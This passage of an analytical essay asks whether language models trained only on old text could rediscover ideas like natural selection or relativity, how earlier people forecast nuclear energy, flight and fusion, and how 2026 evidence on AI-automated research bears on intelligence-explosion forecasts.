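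Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse operations. They may be right, but each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a model with only a 2% chance of making the right change on each attempt would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The models did improve slowly with size. A computer could test each program by running it, so nobody had to judge whether it was right.

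Scientific ideas are harder to grade. The most direct attempt to test a vintage model on them is Machina Mirabilis, a project in which Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to see whether it could reach relativity and quantum theory. Both ideas came after the cutoff, since Max Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. But Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's conversational training used answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models had already learned Einstein's ideas, so a promising remark from GPT-1900 about particles of light would mean little unless the version without conversational training produced it too.

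The wording of the question may also reveal much of the answer. Einstein used the quantum to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light does not give each electron more energy. Mentioning this result in the question gives the model evidence from after the cutoff. It also singles out one important fact from the thousands in the physics journals, whereas Darwin had to work out for himself which facts mattered.

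Graders who know the right answer may then accept something empty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example. Scientists often simplify a complicated system by looking for a few quantities whose current values predict their future values. A "simplification" that replaces every state of the system with zero does this perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed the standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed every time on a further test, which checked whether the simplification preserved anything the scientists had measured.

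Similarly, "light has definite amounts of energy" may sound like quantum theory to a modern reader without predicting anything. A stricter grader would ask how an electron's energy should change with the colour of the light. Einstein predicted that it rises in a straight line with the light's frequency. Graders could also mark some deliberately wrong answers, without knowing which they are, to show how often such answers pass.

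Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that gravity bends light, so the test would cover only the last part of the discovery. The model would also need German training text, because Einstein wrote those papers in German. Talkie was trained mainly on English text and TypewriterLM only on English text, so both models lack much of the evidence that physicists had.

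### A model that stops before Darwin

Nobody seems to have trained a large language model only on text from before 1858 and asked it about natural selection. TimeCapsuleLLM has the earliest cutoff of the models in the table, but its training text runs to 1875, sixteen years after the *Origin*.

A cutoff of 1857 would still be too late, because the training text could include Matthew's book on naval timber. To test discovery, developers would have to end the training text in 1830 or remove every known forerunner by hand. Even then, they would have to decide whether to include Hutton and Wells, who described selection but did not use it to explain new species. With them included, the test would cover only the step from selection to new species.

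The most useful experiment would compare a model trained on everything written before 1831 with one trained without Malthus and another trained without the fossil evidence. If the model without Malthus reached the theory as often as the first, this would support the view that Malthus prompted Darwin's idea without being necessary for it. Researchers could then test the effect of removing a single book, which historians can't do with Darwin's life. Retraining a small model takes fairly little computing; GPT-1914 took 90 hours on eight processors.

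The obstacle is the small amount of old text. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion tokens from more than two centuries, but most are from the nineteenth century, so a collection that stopped in 1830 would have far fewer. A model might also miss natural selection because breeders never wrote down the relevant knowledge.

### What a failure would mean

If GPT-1900 fails to produce relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether physicists could have found it in 1900. The model scored no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, even though its training text contained plenty of physics.

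Poor text quality causes part of the weakness. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on uncorrected scans was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They also built a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and computing budget, and trained it on text from the web. The twin scored higher on average, but removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood closed about half the gap. The rest presumably comes from worse scans and different subject matter.

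Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an idea was within reach at a certain date. If a weak model finds ideas that are within reach only 1% of the time, its failure to find this one lowers that chance to 49.7%. If a strong model finds them 80% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to 17%. How much we learn from a failure therefore depends on how often the model finds ideas that are within reach.

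Researchers can estimate that rate with ideas from before the cutoff. They could remove every mention of a known discovery, such as Harvey's account of the circulation of the blood, from the training texts, leave in the facts that led to it, and see whether the retrained model rediscovers it. A quicker check is to give the model the whole argument for natural selection and ask it to spot a missing step, since a model that can't follow the argument would not have invented it.

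A weak model's success would also be hard to interpret. If leakage has a 1% chance of producing the right answer whether or not the idea was within reach, a success raises our probability that it was within reach from 50% to only about 67%. A strong result would need a capable model, little leakage and few hints, and no vintage model is capable enough yet.

### Are there limits on what a model can discover?

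Some researchers argue that language models can't make real discoveries however large they are. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim that models fail at tasks that go beyond their training text, require causal reasoning it does not contain, or depend on later information. They asked a model to write programs to generate measurements from an electrical circuit, and compared the results with a real experiment. In the invented data, voltage, current and resistance agreed to within a computer's rounding error, whereas readings from real instruments disagree slightly. Even when they gave the model the full experimental procedure, its data missed the range of voltages in which the circuit behaves unusually.

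The experiment shows that people should not accept a model's invented data as measurements. It is weak evidence about whether a model can find new ideas, because a physicist who had never measured the circuit could not have written down its true readings either. Someone who works only from a library will miss such facts, but may still find a better explanation for the facts the library contains.

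*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful mathematical argument. It starts from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Turing. If a naturalist records 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this method to language models in 2024. If a fifth of the facts in the training text appear only once, many other facts must be missing from it. A model whose probabilities match the world will therefore produce unfamiliar statements about a fifth of the time. Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true, so nearly all of these unfamiliar statements would be false.

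Under that assumption discovery is practically impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced it with a frontier of plausible candidates, each of which has a chance between α and β of being true. Leaving out terms for the model's errors and the size of the sample, they showed that the expected share of discoveries D satisfies

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

where μ is the share of training examples whose facts appear only once, and ρ is the share of the model's unfamiliar statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of what the model produces will be discoveries. It must also make mistakes. If half the frontier candidates it proposes are true, it makes one false proposal for every discovery, and if one in a hundred is true, it makes 99.

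The researchers tested the link with μ by training two models on known materials and asking for the exact formulas of materials that entered a database later. The models found more of these later materials when more of the training examples involved a combination of elements that appeared only once. This held when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed, but disappeared when they trained the models on the same examples three or five times. A similar experiment with DNA also supported the theory.

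The theorem bounds the share of a model's statements that are discoveries, so it does not limit what people can discover with the model. If 1% of the model's proposals are right and somebody can recognise a right one, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. The bound matters more when checking is slow, as it was for natural selection. The materials task is closer to filling the gaps in Mendeleev's periodic table than to finding Darwin's theory, since the question supplies the elements and the properties of the missing material.

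*Null Controls* reports a more direct test of whether a model can recognise a reinterpretation, a new theory that makes the same predictions as an old one but assumes less. Einstein's special relativity, for example, kept Lorentz's equations and dropped the ether. The researchers showed pairs of theories to a modern 20-billion-parameter model and asked which theory in each pair was the reinterpretation. Then they disguised the theories by replacing every name.

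| Pair of theories | Named | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model seems to have relied on recognising famous episodes. It could still identify relativity in disguise because the algebra is recognisable whatever the symbols are called, which is another kind of leakage.

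The invented pairs complicate this explanation. The model had no history of them to recall, yet it did far better with the names than without them. The names may have helped by showing what the theories were about, which is a legitimate clue. With relativity excluded, the model scored about 35% on the disguised versions, so something in them may even have misled it. Five pairs and one fairly small model are too few to establish a general limit, and the researchers don't claim one.

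### Answers that nobody knew

New mathematics avoids the problem of leakage, because a model can't have read an answer that nobody had found. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move points around. For example, the rule

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

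changes shapes but preserves areas, and the rule (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked, in effect, whether another polynomial rule can always undo the first if the first changes areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Alpöge's counterexample is in three dimensions.

He announced it in a post on X, which would normally be poor evidence for a major theorem, but mathematicians can check the result without trusting the model or following how it found the answer. Any counterexample of this kind must send two different points to the same place, so they only have to calculate the factor, confirm that it is constant and substitute the two points.

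Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI says it has constructed a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly and breaks down after a finite time. An argument like this is much harder to check, because one mistaken estimate can invalidate a long proof, so the result should count as a claim until independent mathematicians have verified it.

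On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof is in Lean, someone must confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

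The Jacobian counterexample is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange known results. It also bears on a limit that *Null Controls* proposes for physics. Physicists predicted the charm quark, for instance, because it would make certain unwanted processes cancel out in their equations. *Null Controls* argues that a discovery system would have to prove theorems to make such predictions, and the researchers know of no system with a formal theory in which to prove them. Models that produce new mathematics may be able to supply part of what these systems lack.

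But people still chose the question. Keller posed it in 1939, and the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested it for the attempt with Claude. The model therefore started with the equivalent of line 1 in the hints for Democritus. It also worked in a field where a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a model had proposed natural selection in 1830, a naturalist could not have checked the idea by substituting two points.

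## Once an idea had been stated, how well did people foresee its consequences?

After somebody states an idea, people still have to judge whether it will work, how much it would matter and how soon it could happen. They can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Nuclear energy is a useful example because a novelist, a leading physicist and an inventor all wrote or spoke about it years before anyone could test their claims.

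### From a novel to a reactor

H. G. Wells learned about radioactivity from a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms. Atomic engines ruin the coal industry in the 1950s, and airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand in a world war. The bombs keep exploding for days because Wells imagined that they worked by a faster kind of radioactive decay.

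Wells was right that atomic energy would transform war, but he had no idea how anyone would release it. Nothing in his reasoning could have produced his date for when physicists would first make ordinary elements radioactive. It was very close to the actual date, January 1934, but he made so many predictions that a few were bound to come close.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 34 times as much energy as the proton had carried, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. The experimenters therefore put in roughly three million times as much energy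 as they got out. (Rutherford may have been less sure in private. A senior official, Maurice Hankey, later recalled that Rutherford had advised him to keep an eye on the subject.)

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had moved to London in 1933 to escape the Nazis, according to Physics World. He read a newspaper report of the speech and was annoyed that an expert had declared something impossible. By his own account, he thought of the answer while waiting to cross a street. Rutherford's calculation assumed that experimenters would have to supply every particle. But in 1932 James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction would supply its own particles.

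Two neutrons would become four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there would be 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second.

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. The application described a critical size above which the material would explode. He had read Wells's novel two years earlier, and later said it was how he knew what a chain reaction would mean.

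Szilard was wrong about which element to use for a nuclear chain reaction. His patent mentioned uranium and thorium, but he favoured beryllium, because a mistaken measurement of its mass suggested that its nucleus was unstable. Later he favoured indium, but neither element worked. He wanted to test every element but couldn't get the money, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to suggest withdrawing the patent.

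That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann finished a paper reporting that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Uranium was the element Szilard's patent needed. When he heard the news in January, he told the Admiralty to ignore his letter giving up on the patent.

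Scientists could have discovered nuclear fission sooner. Enrico Fermi began bombarding uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and must have been splitting it without realising. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she didn't test the idea and hardly anyone took it up.

### What Szilard could do about it

Katja Grace studied this history for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to check whether Szilard had really foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that several of his important predictions were right. He predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that a bomb using one would be thousands of times more powerful than existing bombs, and that such bombs would matter in the conflict with Germany.

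His attempts to act on these predictions had mixed results. The War Office saw no reason to keep his patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Grace found it unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and concluded that the patent did neither. Keeping the patent secret could not stop chemists in Berlin from studying uranium.

After the discovery of fission, Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard, who told the story, said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking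 precautions. They could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about what to do.

Many physicists held back results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and in 1939 published a paper on the number of neutrons released by fission. Grace thinks the paper led several governments to start nuclear programmes. She also thinks Szilard's efforts to keep results secret probably slowed the German project, though perhaps not in a way that mattered, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

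In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about the bomb. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace is more cautious, because the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Her view fits the record better, because the committee began with a grant of only $6,000 and the effort expanded greatly in late 1941, after a British report had argued that a bomb was feasible.

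Fermi and Szilard's reactor, a pile of graphite with lumps of uranium in it, first ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The graphite had to be very pure, and the Nuclear Museum notes that Szilard worked with suppliers to deal with one harmful impurity, boron. Yudkowsky describes how Fermi precisely calculated in advance that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers. When Fermi's team pulled out a control rod that afternoon, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

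The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the further decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had only watched the neutron counter as the pile grew could not have known this, and might have added bricks until it was too late to stop the reaction. Fermi's forecast was good because he understood the mechanism and had measured its parts.

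### Newcomb and the problem of stopping

The astronomer Simon Newcomb had already used the weight of large birds to cast doubt on flying machines. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he returned to the subject in a New York magazine, *The Independent*. He thought it quite likely that twentieth-century science would find a way to fly between continents, but he doubted that anyone could do it with the materials and engines of his day.

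He also asked how an aeroplane could ever stop. Its speed is all that holds it up, so he thought it would drop as soon as it slowed down. This sounds reasonable, but lift also depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air:

lift = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that rises, up to a point, as the wing tilts. A pilot who tilts the wings enough to multiply C by 2.5 can slow to about 63% of his earlier speed (1/√2.5) without losing lift, and if he does this just above the ground he has only a short way to fall.

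Newcomb could have learned this from work already in print. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896, and Wilbur Wright had published an account of his gliding in 1901. This makes Newcomb's mistake worse than Rutherford's, since Rutherford would have needed to anticipate a process that no one had yet observed.

People who knew far more about flight than Newcomb were also bad at predicting when it would come. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Unlike Newcomb, he kept working on the problem, and he flew in 1903.

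### Fusion

People retell the stories about Rutherford and Newcomb because these sceptics were wrong, so the stories don't show how often sceptics are wrong. Sceptics about the timetable for nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy, would have done well.

Fusion looked at least as promising in 1955 as the chain reaction had in 1934. Physicists knew fusion was possible because it powers the sun, and they had already used it in a hydrogen bomb. The fuel was plentiful, since sea water contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At a United Nations conference in Geneva that year, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

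In January 1958, British researchers announced that their machine ZETA was producing neutrons that seemed to come from fusion. Cockcroft, by then the head of the laboratory, said he was 90% certain that they did. A few months later, the researchers found that most of the neutrons came from another process.

Seventy years after Bhabha's prediction, no commercial power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction, more than the 2.05 its lasers delivered. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the reaction released only about 1% as much energy as they used.

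Fusion is harder than fission because nuclei repel each other. A reactor has to heat them to around a hundred million degrees and hold them together long enough for many to fuse. As researchers built larger machines, they kept discovering new ways for the hot gas to escape. Szilard and Walter Zinn needed only one evening in March 1939 to see that fission gives off neutrons, and physicists had a fission reactor within four years.

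Bhabha was probably right that controlled fusion is possible, but wrong about when it would arrive. We still can't say how important it will be, because even if it works, it might cost more than other sources of power.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives other examples of excitement that faded. In the 1980s many people expected expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules, to replace a large number of office workers. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* also mentions Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at great speed, whose commercial developers have all closed. But Brooks chose failures, just as Szilard's admirers choose a success. Finding out how often forecasts come true requires collecting them without regard to the outcome.

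### Scoring old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, working for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had scored large sets of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He also commissioned a new study, but concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

Vague wording was one of the main problems. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Another forecast from that year was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that did well on intelligence tests but could do nothing else would count.

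Other forecasts were precise enough to check. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.15 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was nearly 370. Both were within about 3%, but that overstates their accuracy, because most of each total already existed when the forecasts were made. Carbon dioxide was already at about 327 parts per million in 1972, so the forecast rise was 53 and the actual rise was about 42.

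Both forecasts extended a trend that people had been measuring for years. Nobody in 1933 had a graph of chain reactions to extend.

The best-known set of scored technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one), and counted it as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% met that standard.

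The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst. Another bad forecast was that nuclear explosives would be used for digging. A US test in 1962 had shown that this was possible by blasting a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert, but the explosions spread fallout, and few people wanted to use them to dig canals.

The figure of 45% depends on Albright's scoring rule. He scored forecasts that had not come true yet but still might as 3. If six judges thought a forecast had come true (2 points each) and two thought it had not happened yet (3 points each), the average was 2.25 and the forecast counted as a failure. The scale also combines timing and possibility in one score, so a forecaster who was right about an invention but ten years early scored closer to one who was simply wrong.

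Even a more generous rule would probably not rescue Kahn and Wiener, who wrote that they would agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers other readings of this remark but thinks it most likely means that they expected about that many to come true. Suppose they gave each one a probability of 92.5%. With 45 successes in a hundred, the average squared error is

0.45 × (0.925 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.925 − 0)² ≈ 0.47

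Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better.

It is still hard to say how skilled the forecasters were, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred forecasts. Some researchers compare forecasters with random guessing instead. In 2013 Shannon Fye and her colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than chance, but Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by how they defined chance. A random guess about whether a country's defence spending will rise, fall or stay the same is right a third of the time, but it isn't clear what a random guess about human hibernation would be.

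Some subjects seem easier to forecast than others. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in a set of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020, which were fairly accurate overall. This is partly because computing had steady trends in speed and cost, an advantage that the population forecasters also had. That is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to forecast AI, but the advantage applies to gradual improvement, and forecasting an intelligence explosion means predicting whether the trend will break.

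The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most careful long-term studies of forecasting, which covered world politics. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined less over time than he had expected from the common claim that Tetlock showed experts do no better than chance after five years. In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues reported that in 25-year forecasts, specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not which borders would change.

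### Good's date

Good's guess that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was at least 25 years too early. But one failed forecast is weak evidence of poor judgment, since forecasts made with 60% confidence should be wrong two times in five.

His view of the consequences also changed. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He still thought the machine was possible and enormously important, but he had reversed his opinion on whether people should want it.

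A wrong date doesn't show that the rest of the argument was wrong. If Szilard had died in 1938, he might well have believed to the end that his idea had failed. But believers in fusion power have been able to make the same defence for seventy years.

### The evidence in late 2026

Researchers now use AI to build AI, so part of Good's argument can be measured. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this as the beginning of the feedback loop, while others see the AI as an ordinary tool, comparable to the programming languages that freed people from writing machine code.

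Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors take the first view seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their main evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

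A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is remarkable, but it measures the share of work that AI does, not the speed of progress. If the 26% took no time at all and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if AI takes on easy tasks or if everyone is waiting for the same computers. Anthropic made the measurement itself, and outsiders can't easily check it.

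Jeong (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that the authors think AI could, within two years, carry out most complex research projects that now take people months. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, falling returns and slow training runs could all prevent it.

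In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. In their account, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and that research produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

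Their estimate starts from two rough facts. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% increase in efficiency. Doubling efficiency also raises the index by about 4.5 points. The acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the amount of effective research, or increase it by about 15% per point.

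To see how much research each point really adds, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. The gain per point is therefore

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the loop slows unless people keep adding researchers and computers. The engineers would have had to report a nearly twelvefold gain to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate.

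This is the best public estimate of whether the loop sustains itself, but the loop may be closer to doing so than the estimate suggests. The researchers cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. With that figure and nothing else changed, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. With a lower estimate of 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless for research to quite useful, so the latest points may have added much more than the early ones. The researchers expect the figure to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

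An acceleration might also stop soon after it started, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two stages that each cost $1 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million, so efficiency doesn't even double. The stage that AI can't improve now accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

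An explosion looks more likely in other economic models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include a second loop, in which AI makes the economy richer and the extra money pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. Basil Halperin worked on both papers, so they don't come from rival schools. The simulation shows what would happen once software research was fully automated, while the 9% describes the situation before that point.

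In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that infinite growth in a finite time is harder to reach than such models suggest, because each round of improvement takes time. If a company needs three months to train a new system, it can complete only four rounds a year, however capable the systems are. Progress could still be extremely fast, but infinite growth in a finite time would require the rounds to keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero.

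### Forecasts of different things

The forecasts made in the past two years vary widely. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. In May 2026 Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to expect the full automation of AI research, and he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor unaided. At the later end, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

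Part of this gap comes from the wording. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A system could build its successor years before it could do the work of the best barristers and head teachers. In 2025 the research organisation METR asked about speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%, that the growth of effective computing power (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029. Someone could consistently accept both Clark's 60% and the forecasters' 8%, because a system could build its successor without speeding anything up if the successor took just as long to train.

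People who agree about dates can still disagree about how much will change. Brooks thinks people confuse a research result with its effect on the world. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and nearly forty years later self-driving taxis were still a small share of the cars in San Francisco. In his view, technologies have needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape an economy.

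This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform every industry within a year or two of a breakthrough. It is a weaker argument against expecting an acceleration inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without first persuading customers or building factories. Progress in AI research could therefore get far ahead of change in other industries. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI improving rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while progress in messier parts of the economy remains slow.
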